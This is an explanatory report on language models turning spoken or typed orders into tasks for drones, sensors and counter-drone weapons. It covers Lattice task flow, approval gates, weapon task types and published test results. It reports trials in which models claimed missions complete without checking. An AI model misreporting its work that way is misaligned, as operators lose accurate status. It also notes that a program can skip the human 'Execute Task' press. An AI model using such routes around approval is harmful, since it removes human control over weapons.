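# Language models as command interfaces to sensors, drones and counter-drone systems

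## What does it mean to command a drone or a sensor through a language model?

A language-model command interface lets a person direct drones, sensors or counter-drone weapons in ordinary words. For example, when an operator says "look at the vehicle north of the bridge", a drone flies toward the bridge and turns its camera on the vehicle. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns the operator's words into an order that other software can carry out, so the operator doesn't need to use a joystick or draw a route on a map.

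Voice control of real drones is already a product. In a park in Leesburg, Virginia, an operator flew two makes of small reconnaissance drone by speaking into a headset, according to heise online's *Primeordial Labs controls military drones with natural language*. The software, Anura, is made by the US company Primordial Labs. By March 2025, the company held contracts with four program executive offices (the military's buying organizations) and five equipment makers, according to Military Times' *Voice controlled drones a military game changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025). General Dynamics Land Systems had agreed to explore the technology on combat vehicles, Singsit reported in October in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (2026). The US Department of Defense is running a contest for voice-commanded drone fleets.

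### What existed before language models

Technology older than language models carries out most of the order about the bridge. It detects the vehicle, tracks its position, places it on a map beside the bridge, and flies the drone there.

Each kind of sensor used to detect drones has its own blind spots. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, gives rough ranges for finding a small drone: a little over 6 miles for radar, 2.5 miles for a receiver that picks up the drone's radio link, 2 miles for an ordinary camera in good light and 1.3 miles for a heat-sensing camera. Radar needs a clear line of sight. The radio receiver has no signal to pick up if the pilot steers through a fiber-optic cable. Microphones are cheap, but town noise interferes with them.

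Tracking software links successive radar echoes and discards false alarms to produce a track, a running record of one object's position and movement. Sensor fusion then combines readings from several sensors into one track for each object. Suppose a radar picks up something moving north of the bridge and a nearby camera picks up a truck. Fusion software has to work out whether the two readings come from the same object. If it gets this wrong, the map shows two vehicles instead of one accurately placed truck, or one vehicle in the wrong place, and any order about "the vehicle" will be based on that error.

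Military users call the resulting shared map the common operating picture, and it is often incomplete. "We need a common air picture that includes drones," Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Integrates Skills*, adding that "we're not there yet". A language model does not supply the missing information by itself. If no sensor has put the truck on the map and the drone's own camera does not find it, the software cannot locate the truck the operator mentions.

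Command and control (C2) software displays a map and sends orders to people and machines. Lattice, the C2 software of the defense company Anduril, uses a separate data structure for each function. In Anduril's *Lattice SDK core concepts*, an "entity" represents anything in the world that is relevant to the map, such as an aircraft or the estimated position of a radio transmitter. A "task" is a structured, machine-readable order to a vehicle, a sensor or a crewed platform. For example, a truck would be an entity, and an order to point a camera at it would be a task.

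Once a drone has its task, vehicle autonomy, the onboard software that navigates and avoids obstacles, carries it out. Drones vary widely in how much autonomy they have, and a cheap one may have no obstacle sensing. Counter-drone systems add effectors, the devices that act on the target, such as jammers, guns or interceptor drones. The US Army's LIDS, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), is a complete example, and no part of it requires a language model. Radar and cameras find the hostile drone, C2 software connects the parts, and an electronic warfare system or a Coyote, a small radar-guided interceptor, stops it. Army officials credited the Coyote with 170 successful interceptions by 2024.

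Parts of the chain use other kinds of AI. An image classifier takes pixels and returns a label, such as "truck", with a score for how well the image fits. CBO notes that automatic target recognition already lets software monitor camera images without a person watching. Anduril's first Sentry surveillance towers ran computer vision and sensor fusion on site and sorted suspected threats independently of an operator. Flight control turns motion readings into motor speeds, and much of it is conventional engineering without machine learning. None of these systems handles sentences, so a news report that "AI" guided a drone to its target may not be about a language model.

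The autopilot and the language model do different jobs because they work at different speeds. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes connecting language models to two widely used autopilots. The autopilot estimates the aircraft's position and stabilizes it hundreds of times a second, while the language model takes seconds to interpret the request and put high-level commands in order. The language model does not plan the flight path, and its only information about the aircraft's state comes from other software. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* similarly concludes that, in combat, small specialized models are fast but narrow, while large general ones can handle complex decisions but are too slow for many drone tasks. The large models also need more computing power than a small drone can carry,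 and if they run elsewhere, an enemy can jam the drone's radio link to them.

### What a language model adds

Language interfaces to machines predate the current models. WS-DL's *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (2026) begins its history with a 2017 interface for planning drone flights. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army researchers create pioneering approach to conversational artificial intelligence* describes JUDI, a US Army laboratory's prototype for two-way conversation between soldiers and autonomous systems. JUDI used a statistical classifier to recognize the purpose of what a soldier said. A classifier sorts input into categories that its designers chose beforehand, which works while soldiers give the kinds of order the designers expected. A large language model can also handle phrasings and combinations that nobody listed, such as "the truck by the bridge,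 no, the other one, and stay high".

The model needs the shared map to act on such an order. Anura uses the common operating picture of the C2 software it runs alongside, so an operator can refer to very recent changes. UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them* gives the example of telling a drone to stare at a tank that has just appeared on the map.

Plain language is an imprecise way to give orders. "Look at the vehicle" doesn't specify the height, the duration, or which vehicle if there are two. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper by Freestone, devotes a chapter to this weakness. A language model can respond to an ambiguous order with a question ("the truck or the van?"), a step that menus and joysticks never needed. It can also guess what the operator meant, and a fluent reply does not show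 the operator that it guessed.

The model's answer then has to become something a machine can execute. The model can write ordinary program code, which is flexible but slow. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a system that restricts the model to a tiny drone language with commands such as take off, move, rotate and sense. The restriction cut the time to generate a program to below half a second, about ten times faster than with free-form code. A short list of permitted commands is also far easier to check than arbitrary code.

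The other common way is the tool call, a structured request from a language model for other software to do something. Ramos Silva and Burke gave their models 98 tools for flying and monitoring a drone. A control loop passes the mission and the tool descriptions to the model, executes the calls it returns, sends back the results and repeats until the model reports that the mission is finished. For the bridge, one call might fetch a list of nearby vehicles and another might send the drone. Each call is only text, so nothing moves until other software accepts it. In this design, a server first checks every command against fixed limits on altitude, speed and area that the model cannot change.

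The equipment for a simple version is cheap. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, connected Anthropic's model Claude to a hobby drone that accepts short text commands over Wi-Fi, such as "takeoff" or "forward 50". The drone streams 30 video frames a second, and the model uses the newest frame each time it makes a decision. Gorpynich has search and rescue in mind but acknowledges that this is a proof of concept, because a fast drone needs most of its decisions within milliseconds.

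Language models can also turn data into words. A screen with two hundred tracks is hard to read, but a model can condense it into a few sentences or answer questions about it. Anduril's documentation lists "generative AI synthesis of track pictures" among the services that developers could build on Lattice.

### Four roles for the model

How much depends on the model varies with the job it holds. The table sets out four roles, using the vehicle at the bridge.

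| Role | What the model produces | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the situation | A summary or answer for a person | "One truck north of the bridge, stationary for ten minutes" |
| Translating an order | A task that matches what the operator asked for | A drone flies to the truck and films it |
| Planning a mission | A series of tasks toward an aim that the operator stated | The operator wants all traffic watched, and the model divides the roads among three drones |
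| Directing an engagement | A task that sends an effector against a target | An armed drone receives the truck as its target |

Describing a situation looks like the least dangerous role for a language model, but there is little evidence of how well models do it in military use. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) explored situation reports by asking Microsoft's Copilot what language models would be good for. Its answers included real-time updates and decision support, but after further prompting, they described the technology as better suited to long-term analysis than to situations that demand immediate judgment. Such answers are weak evidence either way. Even in this role, a model's error can be lethal if a person decides to fire based on a wrong summary.

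When the model only translates an order, the operator has chosen both the object and the action, and can compare what the drone does with the order. When the model plans, the operator leaves more of the decisions to it. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a user might ask all available drones to reach an area and collect data from sensors on the ground. The model infers the intermediate goals and commands the drones one at a time, and coordinated behavior can emerge from many of these small steps. The model continues until the mission succeeds or proves infeasible, or until it is told to stop. Some of the limits, such as a minimum distance between drones, are part of the model's written instructions and hold only as far as the model follows them, whereas the server limits of Ramos Silva and Burke hold whatever the model does.

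Planning also spans very different scales. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Kumar, 2025) presents a language-model planner that directed a drone and a ground robot through missions of up to a kilometer, using maps that the robots built as they went and shared when they had a connection. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a project of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, among US military uses of language models. Thunderforge supports wargaming and planning for whole theaters of war. Officers will argue over a draft campaign plan, but perhaps no one will read a robot's next waypoint.

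Official language is firmest about directing an engagement. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force published a handbook in July 2026, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* reports the handbook's position that AI sorts and flags sensor data but does not decide what to engage. The handbook treats language models as tools for summarizing and organizing information, which is the describing role. But it is an orientation guide, not binding doctrine, and other parts of the Pentagon have wider plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* also lists July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI whose scope includes systems for planning and targeting. Targeting includes much staff work short of firing, so the word alone does not put a model in the fourth role.

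The software does little to separate the roles. Anduril's definition of a task covers both an instruction to a sensor and an "effects-oriented" action, the military phrase for doing something to a target. A model that can write one kind of task can probably write the other. Whether a camera assistant can direct an engagement therefore depends on which tools its integrators connect, which permissions they set and where they require a person's consent.

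### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for that consent come from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains them using the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon, once active, selects and engages targets without further intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons. An operator can be in the loop without steering the weapon. For example, a "fire and forget" missile qualifies because a person picked its target before launch.

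In command software in general, a person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, and a person on the loop can intervene to stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are looking at another screen or the enemy has jammed the radio link, an action that needs approval does not happen, but one that they can only interrupt goes ahead.

An approval gate is a point at which software must wait for a person's consent. Not every confirmation step is an approval gate. Before executing a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, Ramos Silva and Burke's server sends the language model an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code. If the model returns the code, the server executes the command without any person having seen the message.

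A person may also approve one step and have no part in the next. The operator at the bridge might confirm the flight to the truck, while software that someone else configured months earlier governs what the drone may do on arrival. Weapon release is an act, such as firing a gun or launching an interceptor, after which the weapon will take effect unless it fails or someone aborts it. Assessing a particular system means finding out how many steps of integration lie between a general chatbot and weapon release, and who can stop the process at each step. That could be the company that trained the model, the contractor that connected it, the commander who set its permissions or the operator at the screen.

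## How does a spoken order become a task for a machine?

When an operator says "look at the vehicle north of the bridge", speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into a structured order. Command-and-control (C2) software sends the order to a drone, which flies there autonomously, and status reports go back to the operator. A mistake at any stage can still reach the next one in a valid format.

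Anduril publishes the documentation for the middle of this chain. In December 2024, the company released a software development kit that lets outside developers connect their own vehicles, sensors and programs to Lattice (Breaking Defense, 2024). A week earlier, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had awarded Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract to expand Lattice Mesh, which gives frontline units data from over a hundred types of sensor without relaying it through a central hub.

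In Anduril's guides to tasking, either a person fills in a form on a screen or a developer's program writes the order. In a voice interface, a language model would fill in the form. Neither route in the guides uses one, so the example for the stages before the order reaches Lattice has to come from research systems.

### From sound to meaning

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, built a voice interface for a group of drones. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper transcribes the order, and a small language model on a local computer interprets the transcript. The transcripts need some correction because Whisper turned "drone two" into "drone tool", "waypoint" into "eight point" and "show feed" into "Sophie".

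A system that matched exact words would fail on all of these. The language model has instructions to use the context instead. The word after "drone" should be a number, so "drone too" probably means drone two. Each correction is a guess, so the model must also lower its 0-to-1 confidence score by at least 0.1 whenever it corrects the transcript.

An order can be ambiguous even when it is transcribed perfectly. "Stop what you are doing" could mean suspend, which leaves the drone hovering, or abort, which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. Ameri and colleagues' system did not reliably distinguish the two, and they recommend giving the model exact definitions and examples.

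The order about the bridge is also ambiguous. The model can send the drone to look at the truck, as an object on the shared map, or at the place where the truck is standing. If the truck drives off, the drone has to look at the truck's new position in the first case and at the original place in the second.

### Entities, tasks and catalogs

Lattice can express both versions. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, its entities include ships, drones, signals detected by sensors, and control zones on the map. The truck, the drone and a keep-out area around a hospital could therefore all be entities.

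Anduril calls anything that can accept a task a "taskable agent", which is confusing because AI developers use "agent" for a language model that acts through tool calls. Anduril's *Tasks overview* applies the term to vehicles, groups, software services and humans, so Lattice could in principle send a soldier the same kind of structured order it sends a drone.

Before a drone can receive tasks, its software has to announce it to Lattice. The sample program in Anduril's *Integrate an agent* publishes a simulated drone's position and state of health every five seconds, and each record expires after a minute. The record also carries the task catalog, a list of the kinds of task the drone can perform. The sample drone lists two, identifying something by sight and investigating. Lattice sends a vehicle only the tasks in its catalog, according to Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an undated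 guide that appears to be older. If a language model orders a camera drone to do something outside its catalog, the order should not reach the drone.

Outside developers can also define new kinds of task. The simplest examples in Anduril's *Define a task* are empty messages that switch a sensor on or off, so the task's name is the whole order. A survey flight task specifies a target, a flight pattern, and upper and lower limits for altitude and speed.

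These definitions affect which mistakes software can find. A program can reject a minimum altitude that is too low if the task has a separate field for it, but if the developer leaves altitude to the free-text description, someone has to read the description to catch the mistake.

### One reconnaissance order in Lattice

Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* follows a reconnaissance task through the system. The task type, "Objective", accepts either an entity's identifier or a point on the Earth. The example uses only a point, given as a latitude and longitude in San Francisco and an altitude of 100 meters. For the bridge, a language model would have to supply the truck's coordinates in the same form, ideally by copying them from the shared map.

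The program then checks the data against a schema, a formal description of the fields a task may contain and the kind of value each one takes. This check catches a word in a field that should hold a number, but not the coordinates of the wrong bridge. It can also miss errors in altitude, which this format measures from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not from the ground. If a language model wrote "0" for a truck parked on the road, the order would pass the check even though, in most places, that altitude would put the truck in the air or underground.

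The check in the example is also loose. The sample schema describes the two fields but requires neither, so an order with no location would pass. The check runs in the sender's program, so it only helps if the sender runs it, and if the program cannot find the schema file, it skips the check and sends the task anyway. A fielded system would presumably be stricter than sample code written for teaching. Developers can also connect to Lattice in a second way, in which their programming tools enforce the task's structure.

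The program next adds a readable description, an assignee (the vehicle that should carry out the task) and an author. Anduril's *CreateTask*, the reference entry for this function, describes the author as "who or what" is creating the task. The author field holds a user ID if a person creates the task on a screen, or identifies the software service that creates it.

An operator who talks to a language model falls between these two cases, because the operator wanted the truck filmed but the model chose the coordinates. Anduril's samples are inconsistent about who the author is. A program creates the task in both, but one lists a service as the author and the other lists an operator's email address. After an accident, an investigator would want to know who spoke and which software wrote the order, and one author field may not record both. *CreateTask* does not mention any check of the author's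 name against the credentials the program logged in with.

In Lattice's own interface, the operator picks a vehicle, chooses the type of task, sets the location and presses a button marked "Execute Task". According to the older guide, Lattice creates the task only after that press. A language model could therefore fill in the form and leave the operator to approve the task by pressing the button. But a program with valid credentials can call the same function directly, without the button press, so whether a person must approve the order depends on how the integrator connects the model.

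Lattice's Task Manager then routes the task to the assigned drone and marks it "sent". It does not wait for the drone to confirm receipt, so the drone can miss the task if the connection has dropped unnoticed. Lattice can also send a regular signal called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds by default on one type of connection. If the heartbeat stops, the drone's software is meant to reconnect.

The drone's software reads the task and should check that the drone can perform it. It may reject the task, for example because a requested value exceeds the drone's capabilities. If it accepts, it can report each stage in turn: received, acknowledged, "wilco" (radio shorthand for "will comply") and executing. Anduril's sample program skips the earlier reports and sends "executing" as soon as a task arrives.

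The vehicle's autonomy software then uses the location in the task to plan the flight. The operator can follow the reports. A supervisor's program can subscribe to all tasks in the same Lattice environment, regardless of who created them, or only to certain types.

The last report is "done", with or without success. The drone's software can issue it once its own logic registers the objective as met. For a task that contains only a location, this might mean that the drone reached a position and pointed its camera. The report does not show that a truck was there, so the operator has to check the video.

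Lattice can cancel a task immediately if it has not yet sent the task to the drone. Once it has, it passes the cancellation request to the drone, whose software accepts or rejects it. If the software rejects the request, the task continues. Anduril's example of a rejection message is "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled".

Refusing to cancel can be justified, since stopping some maneuvers halfway is more dangerous than finishing them. But a person "on the loop" is there to intervene, and in this design the cancel button only sends a request. The response depends on how the drone's manufacturer or integrator wrote the software that receives the request.

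### Three ways to connect the model

A language model could produce a task like this in one step or stay involved throughout the flight. The research systems follow three broad designs.

| Design | What the model writes | What plans the flight | Best chance to catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | One short structured order, such as "inspect, drone two, this location" | Conventional planning software | Before takeoff, when software or the operator checks the order |
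| Tool loop | A series of tool calls, with a new decision after each result | The model, sometimes with the help of a planning tool | At each call, and in the position that the drone reports |
| Program code | A short program | The program itself | Before the program runs, by reading it or trying it in a simulator |

Ameri and colleagues use their model only as a parser that interprets orders. It must choose from 13 actions, such as inspect, survey, land and abort, and from nine addressees: five individual drones, three teams and "all drones". It labels anything it can't place "unknown". Conventional algorithms then divide the work among the drones.

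The model's answer goes through several checks before it reaches the drones. Software first rejects actions that are impossible at that moment, such as landing a drone that is already on the ground. If the confidence score is very low, the software asks the operator to repeat the order, and if more than one drone fits, it asks which one. Critical commands such as abort always need confirmation. Other orders need it only when the score is moderate, and go through without it when the score is high.

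The confidence score comes from the same model whose interpretation is in doubt, so a wrong interpretation with a high score will pass. In tests, some distorted orders still turned into critical commands that nobody had given. Requiring confirmation also carries a risk, because an operator who shouts "abort" to avoid a collision may not have time to say it twice.

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division of labor to larger aircraft that need airports. A pilot describes a mission in a chat window, and the model extracts the kinds of place involved and any limits the pilot has set. A map service then finds the actual places. One conventional planner selects the stops, another draws a path around restricted airspace, and a control program adds the takeoff and landing patterns. The pilot can change the result after each step, and a safety pilot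 watches the flight and can take over.

The model cannot invent coordinates because they come from the map service. It can still misinterpret the pilot's request, but the pilot then sees the wrong route on a map before takeoff. Yuan and colleagues keep their system at the first of five levels because they consider current models too limited for safety-critical flying. At each higher level the language model takes on another task, first choosing the route, then choosing the detailed path, then coordinating the control systems, and finally flying the aircraft.

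A parser is limited because it runs only before the drone takes off. If the truck later leaves the bridge, the conventional software needs a rule for following it, or the operator has to give another order.

**Tool loop.** A model that stays in contact with the drone can respond to such changes. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, it does so through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A server lists the tools, each with a description and a required input format, and a client inside the application sends it the model's tool calls. With a common standard, developers don't have to write a new connection for each pairing of model and tool.

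The model can reach the drones only through this system's server, which offers four basic tools for finding devices, reading their state, changing a setting and ordering an action. Each drone or sensor publishes a machine-readable description of what it can report and do, using a web standard called the Web of Things. For the bridge, the model might look up the available drones, read their positions, order one to take off and send it to the truck. If the truck then moved and a device reported its new position, the model could change the order.

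Every request passes through the gateway, so it is a natural place for checks. It rejects requests in the wrong format, and the software in front of each drone applies some further rules, such as refusing a takeoff to an altitude of zero or below. But the protocol only standardizes the connection and doesn't determine which actions are safe or which need a person's approval. The general tool for ordering actions works with any action a device publishes, and the model can discover new devices during a mission. Registering another device with the gateway therefore extends what the model can do without changing the model or its instructions.

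The loop also introduces a kind of error that a parser doesn't make. The gateway may confirm only that it received a flight order, so the model has to check later whether the drone arrived. In early trials, models sometimes reported a task complete without checking, repeated calls that achieved nothing, or tried to finish while drones were still in the air or "armed" (with their motors enabled). The developers responded by adding guardrail prompts, short instructions that a controlling program inserts when it detects one of these situations.

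Ordinary software does the detection, but the remedy is to send the model more text, which it may not follow. By design, the user states the aim and the system handles everything from takeoff to landing without further human approval. An integrator could add an approval step at the gateway, but it would interrupt the operator during the flight.

**Program code.** In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, Feng, Snoussi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write code for a simulated drone. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an open model built for programming, on pairs of plain-language commands and matching code. ChatGPT generated many of the pairs, and human developers supplied the code for harder tasks such as tracking an object. When a user types a command, the system displays the code and waits for the user to press "y" to run it or "n"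 to cancel.

This is a real approval gate, but one of the paper's examples shows that a user may still approve faulty code. The user asks the drone to move forward 2 meters. The model's code tells it to move at 2 meters per second for 2 seconds, or about 4 meters. The user presses "y", and the system reports that the command is complete. The extra 2 meters do no harm in a simulator, but Feng and colleagues want to open drones to people without programming skills, who are the least able to find such an error in code.

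A trial run in a simulator would be a better check for such users, because they could watch what the drone does. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* describes an earlier system that tests the model's code in simulation and uses a second AI agent to help improve it. But the code stays fixed once the real flight begins and doesn't adapt to new information. Code can also do more than the user asked for. TypeFly reduces this risk with its short list of commands.

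None of these designs has an automatic check that reliably catches a well-formed order about the wrong truck. Only the operator knows which truck was meant, so the interface has to show the model's choice in a form the operator can judge quickly. Ameri and colleagues suggest highlighting the possible matches on the screen. A ring around a truck on the map is much easier to check than a pair of coordinates or a line of code.

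### Weapon tasks and permissions

Anduril's current guides use harmless examples, such as surveillance flights and sensor switches, but the older *Integrate with Lattice Tasking* lists "Strike", "Smack" and "ReleasePayload" as supported task types alongside searching, monitoring and pointing a camera. Docs.rs' *List of all items*, an index to a published code library for Lattice, contains the same three names. A payload could be medical supplies, but the "Strike" task almost certainly means that Lattice's designers have provided for weapons in the same task system that handles cameras.

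The names do not show which vehicles accept such tasks today. The list may be out of date, and it cannot include the types that customers have defined themselves. Anduril refers developers to their company representative for a full set of definitions.

The older guide also does not specify who may create a strike task, whether a software service can be its author, or whether a second person has to approve it. *CreateTask* has no separate rules for weapons either. Such rules may well exist in the credentials that Anduril issues, in a customer's own configuration or in the weapon itself. The only limit the older guide documents is the catalog, which means that Lattice sends a strike task only to a drone that has declared it can perform one. For such a drone, the guide describes no approval beyond the operator pressing "Execute Task", and a program can bypass that step by calling Lattice directly.

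## How reliably do language models command drones in published tests?

In simulated flights, the better language models complete most simple missions with one drone. They are far less reliable when they command several drones at once, supervise a long mission or work from spoken orders. Few tests used real flights, and most of those took place indoors or inside nets. Each research team chose its own missions and definition of success, so a higher score in one experiment does not mean a better system.

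### Several drones at once

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* tested six models on four missions, with each model commanding ten simulated drones and ten runs of every mission. In the first mission, the drones had to cover a 400-by-300-meter rectangle with their cameras, and the model could call a planning tool that calculates where each drone should go. The second mission was the same, but without the tool. In the third, the drones had to form a star. In the fourth, they had to collect readings from four ground sensors so that the model could decide whether to irrigate a field.

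| Model | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without it | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B, did worse overall and never completed the irrigation mission. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

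GPT-5.2's score rose from 20% with the planning tool to 100% without it, mostly because runs without the tool were scored more leniently. With the tool, a run passed only if the drones reached their assigned positions, landed and switched off their motors, all without a collision. GPT-5.2 often got them into position but failed to finish the landing. Without the tool, a run passed if a single drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. The star formation test, by contrast, was harsh. The software deliberately sent each drone to a distant place in the star, making flight paths likely to cross, and left only 5 meters between neighbors. A sensible planner would avoid such routes. GPT-5.2 had collisions in its ten runs three times, and GLM had two collisions.

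In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The test has 1,500 plain-language tasks, such as searching an area or dividing patrols among drones, and the model receives only what its drones can observe nearby. A general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and acting passed 30.6% of the tasks. An agent with separate steps for memory, planning and checking its own progress passed 57.9%. The software around the model therefore matters a great deal, but even the better agent failed about two tasks in five. Many of those failures were partial, since it passed about three quarters of the individual checks in an average task.

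### One drone and a simple mission

Results are better with one drone. Ramos Silva and Burke had eleven models fly eight missions five times each, on simulated versions of two common autopilots. Six of the missions were routine, such as flying a 60-meter square or flying out and returning to the launch point. Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their routine trials on one autopilot, and seven did on the other. The evidence came from a recorder that the models could not write to, so a model could not pass by claiming success.

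These figures exclude hold time in the first mission, in which the drone had to climb to 20 meters, hold for about ten seconds and land. The drone reached the altitude and landed in all 110 trials, but it held within two seconds of the requested time in only 26. The shortest hold was 1.1 seconds and the longest was 26.7. If hold time is counted, only one model reaches 90% on the first autopilot and three on the second.

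The pass rates are also somewhat inflated because the researchers repeated some failed trials after fixing faults in their own software and scored the new flights instead, but never replaced a passing trial. However, 13 of the failures came from a fault in the researchers' software, which accepted a flight plan and then did not fly it.

An ordinary script without a language model passed all eight missions on the first autopilot, faster and with exact timing. There is little reason to use a language model for a flight that someone can specify in advance, but it is more useful when the request leaves something open. In another mission, the model had to find the nearest hospital through a map service, fly there and return, and it succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. It passed only three of nine trials of a long survey flight.

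### Spoken orders

All of those missions began with typed text. Speech adds another source of error, which Ameri and colleagues measured with 10,000 computer-generated orders. Synthetic voices, based on 14 recordings with 11 regional accents, read the orders aloud, first in clean audio and then with background noise. The software had to identify the action and the drone or team the order was addressed to.

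Even with instructions to correct likely mishearings, the model got both the action and the drone or team right in only 70.5% of clean orders and 62.9% of noisy ones. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 50.6% and 42.5%. In clean audio, the model got the action right in 91.5% of orders and the drone or team right in 75.4%. Numbers and colors cause many of the errors because they often sound like other words.

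The system might do better with a clear speaker, since some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand and the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of 15% of orders. But the short lists of actions and addressees made the task easier than handling a military operator's orders would be.

The most worrying figure is the catastrophic failure rate, the researchers' term for the share of critical commands, such as abort or land, that the system executes in error. The corrections reduced it from 41.4% to 15.3% in noise and from 32% to 7.4% in clean audio, but the researchers' goal is zero. Their rules also require an operator to confirm such commands, but no operator took part, so the rate presumably reflects the errors that would reach an operator for confirmation.

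Some of these errors are easy to fix by choosing more distinctive command words. "Zoom" was the hardest command to recognize because it sounds like "soon" and "zone", but the system almost always recognized "altitude". Radio operators have long chosen code words that are hard to confuse with others.

### From simulation to real aircraft

Ramos Silva and Burke also flew two small quadcopters in netted cages, with a ceiling of 3 meters and a speed limit of 2 meters per second. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors. Of 27 scored trials, 25 passed. In one task, the model had to roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction and then fly one meter in that direction. Models from five companies completed the task on both aircraft, but it took twenty attempts to get the ten successes.

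*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives longer lists of failures. Here the model flies the drone more directly. At each step it receives a camera image and chooses to fly toward a point in the image, turn, pause to reason, or signal that it has arrived. The team flew 100 trials on a DJI Tello, a small hobby drone, with targets that included an umbrella, a person and a toy plane.

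In real flights, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a visible, stationary target in all five attempts and found a hidden one in four of five. It failed all ten trials with moving targets, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in two of ten. Both had followed moving targets in at least 40% of simulated trials, but real video and radio links add a delay to every step. The best model in real flight was a small one, with 2 billion parameters, that the team had trained on drone data. It chooses an action in 0.6 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for the two large models. It succeeded in 55% of real flights but only 31% of simulated ones, so simulation can also underestimate a system's real performance.

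*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes outdoor tests partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. A drone that ran a small language model onboard received four missions around an urban office park and carried out three correctly on the first try. In the fourth, the user mentioned construction in the northern parking lot and asked the drone to check, but the model confused the northern lot with the southern one. Wheeled robots using the larger GPT-4o over a network completed 12 of 14 missions, although in two of those 12 a person had to take over briefly because the robot failed to detect an obstacle.

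Together, these three projects include about 150 trials with real drones. The trials show that the approach works outside a simulator, but there are far too few of them to estimate how often a rare, serious error would occur.

### Commanding and piloting

Park and colleagues found that language models controlled four simulated drones more reliably by giving commands than by flying them directly. In one setup, a single model received all four camera images and moved all four drones itself. In the other, it wrote a short command for each drone, such as to go to a particular sign and read it, and a separate, faster model flew each one. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of trials when it flew the drones and 93% when it gave commands. For GPT-5, the rates were 13% and 60%.

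A single model piloting all four drones was slow because it had to work out four moves before any drone could act, so the fleet moved about 8 times a minute. With a separate model for each drone, the fleet moved 29 times a minute. Small models also often gave all four drones the same instruction, regardless of what each camera showed.

The commander's scores warrant some caution because a trial counted as a success if any drone declared its arrival near the right target, with no penalty for wrong declarations. In the easiest task, four drones searched four parked cars for a certain license plate. If each drone flew to a different car and declared its arrival, one was bound to be right. A 2-billion-parameter model that never succeeded at piloting a single drone scored 90% as commander on this task. The hardest task is more informative because the commander had to add three numbers that the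 drones read from signs and send a drone to the target matching the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 80% of those trials, and no other model exceeded 40%.

Controlling a robot's joints is harder still. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, found that language models mostly failed when they controlled joints directly and did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller. The best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it directly controlled a simulated robot arm. In tests with legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated its response. Without the pause, a robot would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

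By November, models could do more when controlling a robot's whole body. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials with a simulated humanoid, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Each model first had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine.

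A drone operator can avoid most of this difficulty because the autopilot does the flying. A model's poor score on a dishwasher task is therefore weak evidence of whether it can send a drone to a bridge. The remaining errors in drone command mainly involve meaning, memory and time.

### How orders go wrong

The failures fall into five broad types, and different safeguards can catch them.

| Failure | Example | What could catch it |
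|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | "Drone two" becomes "drone tool" | Software, if no such drone exists; otherwise the operator |
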